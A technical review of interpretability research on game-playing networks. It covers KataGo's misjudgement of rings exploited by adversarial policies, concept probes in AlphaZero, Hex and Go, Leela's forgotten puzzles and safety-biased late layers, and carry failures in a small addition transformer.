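Wang and colleagues added an analysis of KataGo's activations to a 2023 version of their paper. They compared positions containing a ring with almost identical positions in which the ring was broken or incomplete. To make each pair, they changed the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or moved a stone by one point. The safety of the groups and the best next moves stayed the same, and the score changed by at most one point. Many KataGo networks nevertheless evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently.

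The team examined three such pairs, two with a doomed ring and one with a safe ring. A fourth pair, with a ring that was already broken in both positions, served as a control. They also compared nine saved versions of KataGo's network, the last two of which had trained on ring positions.

On a ring position, the activations of the nine versions were similar up to about layer 11. The most recent version then began to differ, most clearly from around layers 21 and 22. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board between this version and the one the adversary had attacked. The same channels stood out when the team compared the intact and broken rings within the attacked network. The difference was fainter for the safe ring and absent in the control pair.

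Training on rings and breaking a ring affected the same small part of the network, which makes it more likely that these channels are connected with the weakness. However, the team examined only a few positions and did not report removing or patching the channels, so the channels might register the error without causing it. Wang and colleagues also point out that the differences between versions begin in earlier layers, and that layer 26 may not be where the problem originates.

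The finding is also only indirect evidence for double counting. A running total passed from stone to stone should appear along the ring first, but these channels differed everywhere on the board. They may encode a later judgement based on such a total, or something unrelated. A more direct test would be to train a probe to read liberty or eye counts from ordinary groups and then apply it to rings. If Wu is right, the probe's count should exceed the true count and keep rising through successive layers. Patching activations from a run with a broken ring into a run with an intact one could then show whether correcting the count also corrects the evaluation.

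The vision transformer experiment tested a different part of the explanation, the role of convolution. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* lists six programs that are vulnerable to cyclic attacks, all built on convolutional networks. The transformer was vulnerable too, so convolution cannot be the whole cause. KataGo might still double count for the reason Wu gave, and a transformer might learn a similar faulty rule or fail in another way. Wu had said beforehand that he did not know whether a transformer would do better. The result does not weaken the other half of Wu's explanation, the shortage of rings in self-play.

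### How the findings fare on the five questions

| Finding | Evidence | Unknown beforehand? | Failing inputs named? | Confirmed by running the model? | Usable by an opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble counting liberties | Outputs | Yes | Large groups short of liberties | Yes | Yes, against KataGo without search |
| Wu's early ring tests | Outputs | Apparently | Groups that form a large ring | Yes, by Wu's account | Yes, as the attack later showed |
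| Du's passing prediction | Weights | Apparently | Attractive moves on one row | Yes, on four boards | Not shown |
| Du's ladder channel | Activations | No, ladders were a known difficulty | No | Yes, as an account of correct judgements | Not tested |
| Channels at layer 26 | Activations | No | No, the attack had supplied them | Differences observed, cause not tested | Yes, but already known |

For the ring, the answer to the fifth question, whether black-box testing would have done as well, is clearly yes. Wu found the misjudgement by trying positions, and the adversary found a way to exploit it by playing games. Neither needed access to the network's inner layers.

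The double-counting argument does not depend on trained weights. Someone who knew that convolution passes information between neighbours could have predicted from the network's design that running totals might fail on a ring, then built a few ring positions and tested them. Wu gave the argument only after the attack, and he described the problem as intuitive "in retrospect".

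## Probing chess, Hex and Go networks for human concepts

Three teams trained probes on game networks to see which human concepts the networks had learned. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies chess. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studies Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) studies two Go networks, including ELF OpenGo, which misjudges rings. None of the teams set out to find exploitable weaknesses. But if a program loses because it encodes some concept poorly, an attacker could use probes to find where to start, a risk that Lovering and colleagues mention.

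### How a concept probe works

In these studies a concept is usually a function that takes a position and returns a number. For example, one function returns 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise, while a mobility function scores how freely the pieces can move. Researchers compute the function for thousands of positions and use the results as the probe's labels.

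For each labelled position, the researcher records the activations z of one layer. A layer of AlphaZero's chess network has 16,384 of them. The probe estimates the concept as

w · z + b

where w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe then converts this sum into a probability. Training chooses the w and b that minimise

average of (estimate − label)² + λ × (sum of |w| over all weights + |b|)

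The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. This penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a few activations. Without it, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit chance patterns in its training positions. The probe must also stay simple, because a more powerful one might compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the activations.

The score comes from positions that the probe did not train on. For a numerical concept it is

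r² = 1 − sum of (label − estimate)² / sum of (label − average label)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0.

A probe can score well even if the network has learned nothing about the concept, so researchers also run controls.

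| Control | What a high score on the control would mean | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Train the probe on the raw input | The concept is easy to read from the board itself | McGrath and colleagues, Tomlin and colleagues |
| Give the probe random labels | The probe can fit anything | McGrath and colleagues |
| Probe an untrained network with random weights | Randomly mixing the inputs is enough to expose the concept | Tomlin and colleagues |
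| Rearrange the cells of every board in the same random way | The probe does not need the shapes that matter in the game | Lovering and colleagues |

None of these controls can show whether later layers use the concept.

### What AlphaZero's chess network encodes

McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games, typically training each probe on 100,000 positions and testing it on another 30,000. They probed for the components of the hand-written evaluation function in the chess engine Stockfish 8, plus 116 concepts of their own, such as forks and pins. They probed every layer of the network at many checkpoints from a million-step training run.

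Before training step 16,000, linear probes could barely read Stockfish's overall evaluation from the network. By step 64,000, they predicted it with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. Many other concepts became more readable from about step 32,000. The network learned to encode whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so it computes some consequences of the opponent's next move without search. Threats and material imbalance were most readable in early layers and much less so in later ones. The later layers may discard this information after using it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

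The least readable concepts mostly involved pawns. The probe's penalty may explain this more simply than a blind spot in AlphaZero would. A board usually has more pawns than other pieces, so the relevant information is spread over many activations, and the penalty may prevent the probe from using enough of them. The study did not test whether AlphaZero handles these pawn structures badly.

To connect the concepts with the network's judgement, McGrath and colleagues also predicted the value output v from a list of concept values c:

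v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. When c contained only differences in piece counts, the weights approached the conventional piece values by step 128,000. With six broader concepts, material began to matter at about step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from step 32,000.

Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, reached similar conclusions by reviewing 100 games from each of several matches between saved versions. In Kramnik's view, the version from step 16,000 lost because it misjudged material, and the one from step 32,000 underestimated attacks that the step 64,000 version evaluated correctly. This is the study's closest link between concepts and losses. However, it concerns partly trained networks, and neither analysis used their internals. Kramnik reviewed only the games,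 and the value analysis used only positions and the network's final output.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's evaluation was most wrong. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search, whereas AlphaZero's network has to take them into account. A probe's errors can therefore reveal a pattern the researchers were not testing for, although this one was a difference between two engines rather than a mistake by AlphaZero.

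### Combining probes with tests of play in Hex

Lovering and colleagues probed an AlphaZero-style Hex program for nine patterns that human players learn. One is the bridge, in which either of two cells would connect two pieces, so if the opponent fills one, the player fills the other. Another is the dead cell, an empty cell that cannot affect the result no matter who fills it.

The team trained each probe on artificial boards, 2,500 per pattern, and then tested whether the program used the pattern in play. On each of 100 further boards, the program would win if it answered the opponent's threats as the pattern requires, and lose otherwise. In the tests for dead cells and the related "captured" cells, the program only had to avoid filling them.

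By the end of training, the program could use all the connecting patterns to win. Its play improved before the probe scores did, because search found the right replies first and the network learned the patterns later by imitating the search. For a while, the program could use concepts that its network hardly encoded, so an attacker who picked targets by their low probe scores would have chosen badly. Probes detected ladders easily, but they did nearly as well on the rearranged boards, so the high scores were weak evidence that the network had learned anything about ladders.

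Dead and captured cells had lower probe scores, and the program still made pointless moves in 25% of the tests involving them at the end of training, so poor encoding and poor play coincide here. But when a game is already decided, a pointless move doesn't change the result, so self-play gives the program no reason to avoid it. The team did not check whether the program and the probe made errors on the same boards, or show that an opponent could gain from the pointless moves.

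### Probing Go networks for words in players' comments

Many Go concepts are hard to define by a rule, so Tomlin and colleagues took labels from 458,182 comments that volunteers wrote on 9,524 games. For each of 30 common Go terms, a probe predicted whether the comment on a position would contain that term. The team also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board. They studied ELF OpenGo and a much weaker network that learned by imitating human games.

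They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Label | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| "Ko" (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Atari" (a threat to capture) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Average of all comment terms | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Average of patterns found by rule | 0.96 | 0.98 |

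Probes predicted the comment terms significantly better from the trained imitation network than from a random one of the same design. Reviewers often don't mention what both players can see, so the modest score for "eye" doesn't mean that the networks are bad at recognising eyes.

The imitation network played at amateur level and ELF OpenGo is superhuman, yet their average probe scores differ by only 0.02. Scores that barely distinguish the two are unlikely to reveal a narrow weakness in the stronger one. Tomlin and colleagues presented these results in May 2022, before the cyclic attack became public. They probed ELF OpenGo for eyes, the concept that Wu later suspected of causing the trouble with rings. The scores did not reveal the problem because the probes tested whether eyes were present in ordinary games, where large rings are rare.

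### Encoded concepts that the network does not use

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a network can leave a readable concept unused. The team studied Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. Maia-2 uses the same weights at every rating, but at a low rating it blunders as a weak player would. The team collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones.

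Probes for 172 concepts averaged about 96% accuracy, with almost no change between rating settings. In 93.6% of the positions, the move chosen at a high rating dealt with at least one of these concepts, such as a threat to a piece, that the move chosen at a low rating failed to deal with. The team then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when the new final layer was trained only on activations from the highest setting. The activations therefore contained the information needed for the better move even when the network blundered.

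Maia-2 is a special case because its training rewards it for reproducing human mistakes. But *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports a milder version of the effect in AlphaZero. Steering AlphaZero's activations towards a concept helped its policy network solve more puzzles that call for that concept. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a more direct measure of concept use in Leela Chess Zero, based on how much the moves favoured at each layer would raise or lower a concept's value.

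These results weaken the case for predicting losses from probe scores. A program can lose even when it encodes the relevant concept well. It can also win despite encoding a concept badly, because search makes up for the gap or the concept rarely matters. None of these studies picked a concept that a strong program encodes poorly, predicted that an opponent could exploit the gap, and tested that prediction in games.

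### Discovering concepts without labels

Schut and colleagues tried to find chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for the sparsest direction v that satisfied

v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

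at every step along the lines, or the reverse for something that the plan avoids. Each such direction was a candidate concept.

To filter the candidates, the team trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and kept the concept only if this helped the earlier version match AlphaZero's moves on new examples. This removed 97.6% of candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping directions that were easier to build from the activations of AlphaZero's own games than from those of human games. Four grandmasters then each attempted 12 to 16 puzzles, studied examples of the surviving concepts, and attempted the same number of new puzzles. Their scores were 6 to 42 percentage points higher on the new puzzles, though each set was small and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

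That standard suits learning from AlphaZero but not finding its mistakes. If AlphaZero favoured a line because it misevaluated the position, the method could extract that error as a concept, and the student would get credit for copying it. Rings are also the opposite kind of gap, a concept that people have and the network lacks, so there may be no direction to find.

Sparse autoencoders allow a broader search for concepts. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained one on Leela to separate features that good and bad lines share from features that distinguish them. Some hand-picked features seemed to respond to piece safety and rook threats. But a classifier that used all the features to tell good lines from bad ones reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.58. Guessing would score about 0.5 if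 good and bad lines were equally common.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) later checked such interpretations more strictly in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke down all of Leela's attention and MLP layers into sparse features and tested some of their interpretations against written rules. One feature seemed to detect checkmate threats by the opponent's queen. The rule confirmed 67% of its activations, but the feature was active for only 10% of the threats the rule found. Leela may still have detected the other 90%, because one concept can be split across several features, so an inactive feature is poor evidence of a blind spot. Someone also has to name the features, and a person who has never thought about rings may not recognise a feature that responds to them.

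### A hypothetical probe for two eyes

Suppose a researcher in early 2022 wants to know whether KataGo can distinguish safe groups from unsafe ones. The researcher chooses the concept "this group has two eyes", uses a rule to label groups in ordinary positions, and trains a probe on the activations at each group's stones. The raw-input control is essential here because Wu gave KataGo an input that marks areas which stay safe even if their owner passes every turn, so a probe might identify many two-eyed groups from that input alone.

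Suppose also that the probe classifies 98% of 30,000 test positions correctly and that the controls do much worse. The researcher now applies the probe to rings without two eyes.

| Probe's answer | KataGo's judgement of the ring | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two eyes | Safe | KataGo may count one eye repeatedly, as Wu suspects |
| Not two eyes | Safe | This layer has the right information, and the error arises elsewhere |
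| Two eyes | In danger | Later layers correct or ignore the error |
| Erratic on all rare shapes | Either | The probe does not work outside its training data |

The first result would be the most valuable. If activation patching confirmed it, the researcher could look for other shapes that lead KataGo to count an eye twice. If KataGo then failed on one of those shapes, the researcher would have predicted a weakness before observing it.

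In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained concept probes on a chess network using standard positions, then tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces. Accuracy fell by 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of probe. They concluded that the network relies on memorised patterns. However, probes trained only on Chess960 often did even worse, perhaps because there were just 240 positions, so the drop may partly reflect the probes or the data. The drop was also a poor guide to playing strength, which was already known to fall from grandmaster to near amateur level in Chess960.

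All of this assumes the researcher thought to test rings. By Wu's estimate, fewer than 0.1% of games naturally produce a troublesome ring, so the 30,000 test positions would contain at most about 30 such rings. Even if the probe failed on every one, its accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. The researcher could inspect the probe's errors, as McGrath and colleagues did, but there would be about 600, and rings would make up no more than one in twenty. Rings might stand out if the probe was unusually confident about them. A computer could also generate strange shapes and flag those where the probe and the rule disagree. The researcher would then need to think of eyes, but not of rings.

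The same search works without a probe, because KataGo already has an output that predicts whether stones are dead or alive. Wang and colleagues note that this output lets KataGo propose dead stones for removal on Go servers. A researcher could compare the output with the true status of each group, or place a ring of stones on the board and check the prediction. The probe would still help explain the error, for example by showing whether KataGo miscounts eyes or liberties.

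## Tracing how chess networks choose a wrong move

A network can hold the right information and still play the wrong move, so finding that information with a probe doesn't explain the mistake. To explain it, researchers have to trace the calculation from the board to the chosen move. They have done this for Leela Chess Zero (Leela), the engine on which Fluri and colleagues ran their consistency checks. Most of this work covers only Leela's policy network, which picks a move in a single pass without search.

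### How the network looks ahead

A policy network might work out future moves internally, or it might only recognise patterns in which a certain move is usually good. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela's network works out at least some future moves. The network they studied is a 15-layer transformer rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activations for a single square.

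The team started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They kept the puzzles that Leela solved and a smaller network could not, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black takes it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The team counts each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

For activation patching, they made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's answer but hardly affected the smaller network's, because such changes probably matter only to a player that calculates. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move:

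log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the move's probability. In early layers the changed square mattered most, and in late layers the square where the first move lands. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move became unusually important, even though no piece would arrive there for another two moves. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important of the remaining squares averaged only 0.55.

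Attention has to carry this information to the first move's landing square, because the network scores a move using only the squares where it starts and ends. One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often does this. A head has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, and each weight sets how much information passes between its two squares. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the one weight linking the third move's landing square to the first move's. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than that of zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

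They also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(first)) + c

where h(y) holds the activations at square y, h(first) holds those at the first move's landing square, and training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

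Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the seventh move, which is the player's fourth. The probe still found that move's landing square more often than a probe on a random network did, but its accuracy was low. Cruz also tested the network on 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it compares the two.

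The mechanism depends on the kind of position. Head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the first piece where it lands, and in lines that end in checkmate. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head stands out. Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. These studies also focused on puzzles the network gets right, which is a bigger limitation for finding weaknesses.

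### Puzzles that the middle layers solve

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by a team at the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI, applies the same tests to puzzles that Leela gets wrong. The team first needed to see which move each layer favours. The usual logit lens does not work on Leela because the network rescales its running sum after every addition:

new vector = normalise(2.34 × old vector + layer output)

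A vector from a middle layer has therefore not gone through the rescaling that the final step requires. The team solved this by setting the output of every later layer to zero while keeping the rescaling. This gives a full set of move probabilities after each layer, without training anything new.

They tested whether these probabilities were meaningful by having the layers play one another. Ratings rose from 609 after the first layer to about 1,000 by the sixth, stayed near that level for several layers, and then climbed to 1,670 after the second-to-last layer and 2,268 after the last.

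A forgotten puzzle is one where some earlier layer ranks the correct move first but the final output does not. The team applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to the Lichess puzzles, and also required the network to find the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Several other Leela networks also had forgotten puzzles.

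In one example, White can give up a rook on g7 to win Black's queen. The network instead makes a quiet king move.

| Layer (numbered from 0) | Rook sacrifice | King move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.7% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 80.7% | 6.2% |
| 13 | 50.8% | 30.4% |
| 14 (final) | 31.6% | 53.0% |

Many forgotten puzzles look like this. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involve sacrificing material at some point in the solution, compared with 26% of the solved ones. The share rises to 87.3% among the 8,648 filtered puzzles, but the general set gives a fairer comparison because the filters select for sacrifices, which weak networks miss. In 68.3% of the filtered puzzles, the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one.

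Look-ahead still works in these positions. The third move's landing square is again unusually important, and a probe can identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 2,068 forgotten puzzles, patching had detected look-ahead and layer 13 still ranked the correct move first. Cutting the one weight in L12H12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting the head's other 4,095 weights did so in 9.8%.

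These figures show that look-ahead contributes to the correct answer in many forgotten puzzles, but they don't show that the network worked out the win in all of them. Information can travel by other routes, so 29.9% is a lower bound. But a middle layer can choose the right move for a poor reason. In the example above, the rook sacrifice already ranked first after the first layer, which plays at a beginner's level and probably just favors captures. Even layer 13 gives the correct move a median probability of only 26% across the forgotten puzzles. "Solved and then forgotten" is therefore too strong for some of them.

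### A preference for safety

To see what changes in the late layers, the team measured how the moves favoured at each layer would affect concepts such as king safety and threats, using Stockfish's definitions. For a concept c, a layer's preference is

preference = sum over legal moves m of p(m) × (c after m − c before m)

where p(m) is the probability that the layer gives to m. They averaged this over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. Late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and put less weight on attacking.

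This correlation might not explain the forgotten puzzles, so the team tested it by steering. They again used ordinary game positions, this time to calculate which direction in the activations would most increase the final preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations at layer 13 in the opposite direction, by half their average length. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose the settings.

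On the general set, steering raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before, and failed 129 that it had solved. Steering along random directions helped much less. When the team chose the best concept on half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, a concept related to safety came out best in all 200 random splits.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors. However, with steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so steering does more than keep the last layer from discarding a correct answer. It also makes the network attack more readily, and attacking is the right choice more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions. The team measured the benefit on puzzles, not in full games, where steering might make Leela weaker.

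The last layer also adds about 600 rating points, and in 92.7% of the solved puzzles it brings the move probabilities closer to the targets that training would have used. Removing it to recover the forgotten puzzles would make the network much weaker.

### Training targets and search

The network learns to match a search's visits, so a search that undervalued sacrifices would teach it to avoid them. The team ran Leela's training search on every forgotten puzzle. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles, so the training target would have been right. The team thinks that these positions probably never came up in training, and that the network learned a preference that suits ordinary positions and applied it where it does not fit.

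The same result means search can correct the network. The team ran the complete engine with different numbers of visits, and tried a version that takes its move probabilities from layer 13.

| Visits | Forgotten, normal engine | Forgotten, using layer 13 | Solved, normal engine | Solved, using layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
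| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

The last layer means more search is needed to find the correct move, but a modest amount is still enough. Search is much less effective against KataGo's trouble with rings, which persisted even at ten million visits per move.

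The value network probably explains much of this difference. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value network rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy network's move, so search only has to try the sacrifice to find that it is good. KataGo's value network was wrong about rings, so searching more positions often produced the same wrong evaluation.

A few of Leela's errors resemble KataGo's. The training search missed the correct move in 49 of the 8,648 puzzles, and in most of these the value network rated the position after the correct move as losing. These errors would be a better place to look for a serious weakness than the thousands of errors that a short search corrects.

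### A missed checkmate and a pawn on g2

Lin and colleagues traced a single wrong move in much more detail, using a newer Leela network called BT4. Their method replaces the network's layers with sparse imitations that are easier to inspect. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a replacement layer learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so its features represent steps in the calculation. For an MLP with input x, it computes

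z = the 30 largest entries of (W x + b), with the rest set to zero

output ≈ D z + d

where training sets W, b, D and d, and z has 16,384 entries, one for each feature. For attention, the team trained 16,384 small heads per layer, each carrying a single number between squares, and again allowed only 30 to be active on any square. In every layer the imitation captured more than 60% of the variation in the original output, so it may miss some steps.

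The team then built what they call a reasoning pathway for a move:

1. Remove the contribution of each active feature in turn, and record how much the move's probability changes.
2. Keep the features with the largest effects, which in the main example meant 200.
3. Remove each of these, and record which features in later layers change.
4. Link the pairs with strong effects into a graph from the board to the move.

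In the main example, White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%. Its top choice is a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%, and its third is a queen capture on d7, at 26.1%.

Parts of the pathway make sense in chess terms. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. It is correctly inactive on h7, which the rook cannot defend. When the team copied the feature's activation to h7, as if the rook defended it, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%.

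The low probability the network gave the checkmate, 28.8%, is harder to explain. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes White's position look secure and that this biases the network towards cautious moves. They tested two links in this explanation. First, the pawn protects White's queen, and removing the pawn feature weakened a later feature connected with queen exchanges by 37%. But suppressing this later feature directly raised the probability of the checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points. Second, turning off the pawn feature moves a feature for possible rook or queen checks from g2 to g7. Copying this feature to g7 in the original position lowered the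 probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points.

Those effects are small compared with a rise of 63 points, so most of the pawn's influence remains unexplained. Excessive caution also fits the position poorly, because the network prefers a capture that gives check, so the example is weak evidence for the safety preference found at Fraunhofer HHI.

The evidence also comes from only one position. Without search, BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 puzzles with a checkmate in one move, failing about 80. White starts every game with a pawn on g2, so BT4 would have failed far more often if that pawn regularly caused it to miss checkmates. A useful next step would be to work out from the pathway what else must be true of a position for BT4 to miss the checkmate, predict which of a new set of checkmates it will miss, and then test those predictions. The obvious black-box comparison would be to delete pieces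 one at a time, which would have found the g2 pawn without any features.

### Flagging errors without an answer key

Both studies explain errors after the fact, because they started from positions with known answers. A puzzle counts as forgotten only when someone knows the correct move and has seen the network choose another. To predict errors in advance, a method would have to pick out likely ones when nobody knows the right move.

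Most layers disagree with the network's final answer most of the time. In ordinary positions, the middle layers rank the moves in an order that has little in common with the final one. Disagreement is therefore a weak signal except in the last few layers, which usually match the final order more closely.

A tester could flag every position in which layer 13 and the final output rank different moves first. As a rough estimate from the results in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, this would catch at least 3,780 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, because layer 13 ranks the correct move first in 43.7% of them. It would also raise about 5,500 false alarms, because the two top moves differ in 23.3% of the 23,601 solved puzzles.

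The balance between false alarms and forgotten puzzles would be worse on a more typical collection. The steering results imply that only about 450 of the 10,000 general puzzles are forgotten, while 8,860 are solved. At the same rates, there would be about 2,000 false alarms for at most 450 forgotten puzzles. The true number may be lower, because the solved puzzles behind the 23.3% figure are unusually hard. No layer solved the other 690 or so general puzzles, so a better move can't be recovered from the earlier layers.

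The value network would probably give a better signal. A tester could use it to evaluate the position after each legal move (typically 30 to 40) and flag the original position if another move scores much better than the chosen one. In the rook example, the value network gave White a 99.5% chance of winning after the sacrifice and less than 1% after any other move. The tester would not need to know the correct move, but someone would still have to measure how often this method raises false alarms.

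This check uses only final outputs, so it counts as testing from outside. Running a longer search and comparing its move with the network's first choice is also an outside test. At 2,048 visits, that comparison would flag 99.1% of the forgotten puzzles and raise almost no false alarms on the solved ones. Layer disagreement therefore has little practical use for finding Leela's errors. It might be more useful in a network that has no search and no separate value output to compare against.

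None of these checks is sure to catch an error like KataGo's. If every layer evaluates a ring wrongly, there may be no disagreement between layers to detect, and comparing evaluations will not help when the evaluations are wrong.

### From a wrong move to a won game

Neither study tested Leela against an opponent who steers games towards positions where Leela chooses a wrong move. The Lichess puzzles come from real games, but Leela did not play the moves that led to them, and it might avoid such positions when choosing its own moves.

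An opponent who tried to exploit a forgotten puzzle would also take a large risk, because Leela has a winning move in that position and the opponent loses if Leela finds it. With 800 visits, Leela finds the winning move in 97.8% of the known cases. The opponent would need either a Leela that searches very little or a way to reach the rare positions where search also fails. Even if Leela misses the win, its quiet move may still lead to a draw.

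A convincing test would begin with a written prediction based on the network's internals, for example that Leela will choose a wrong move when its only winning move is a sacrifice and it also has a quiet move that reduces the opponent's threats. Researchers would then train two adversaries against a fixed copy of Leela, starting from normal opening positions and using the same amount of compute. Both would be rewarded for their results, but one would get an extra reward for reaching the predicted kind of position. If the adversary with the extra reward won more games, or reached the same win rate sooner, knowledge of the internals would have helped.

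The researchers would need to repeat this test at several search settings, since beating the policy network alone is weak evidence that the full engine can be beaten. They should also use a strong independent engine to confirm that Leela had a winning move when it made its mistake, and check that weaker players can beat the new adversary, as they can the one trained against KataGo.

An easier first step would be to run the layer readings on games that Leela has already played against varied opponents and count how often a forgotten win appears. If such positions almost never arise, the adversary would have to create them, and its early training games would soon show whether it can.

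## Small networks whose failures were derived from their circuits

When a network does only one simple task, researchers can trace far more of its mechanism than anyone has traced in Leela. They also know the right answer to every input, so they can easily check whether a predicted failure is real. The best examples come from small transformers that add numbers or judge strings of brackets, and from an early language model completing simple sentences.

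### Addition and chains of carries

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers. The training data covered 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, too few for the network to rely on memorised answers. People add from right to left because carries move that way, but the network has to write its answer from left to right. It must therefore compute the carries from the lower digits before it writes those digits.

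For a middle digit of the answer, the network uses three attention heads:

1. One head adds the two digits in that column and drops any ten.
2. Another detects whether the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
3. The last detects whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more.

The MLP then appears to look up the answer digit for each of the 60 possible combinations, though Quirke and Barez did not test this step. If s₀ is the sum of the digits in the column itself, and s₁ and s₂ are the sums in the next two columns to the right, the network computes

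digit = (s₀ + carry) mod 10

where the carry is 1 if s₁ ≥ 10, or if s₁ = 9 and s₂ ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise.

A column that adds up to 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one. When two such columns are next to each other, as in 555 + 446, a carry can come from three columns away, where this mechanism cannot detect it.

| Column | Digits | Correct answer | Answer from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
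| Thousands | 0 + 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 5 + 6 | 1 | 1 |

The formula computes the thousands digit from the hundreds and tens columns. Each of these columns adds up to 9, so the formula detects no carry and gives 0001 instead of 1001.

The network did fail on sums like this. It handled carries that passed through a single 9 but was unreliable when they passed through several. A second network, trained from a different random start, had the same weakness. Quirke and Barez give no error rate for these sums, but Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, put the one-layer model's overall accuracy at 99%. They report that it answers 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. The formula predicts the missing 1 at the front but not the 9. A network that looked only one column to the right would answer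 0901, so the original account may overstate how far this network looks.

Quirke and Barez say that their analysis predicted the failure and experiments confirmed it. However, part of that analysis concerned addition itself: they listed the steps that any correct method needs, then used the list to sort the training examples, and long chains of carries stood out as the difficult group. Black-box testing would also have found the problem quickly, because about 1.35% of random five-digit sums, or about four in every 300, contain a carry followed by two columns that each add up to 9.

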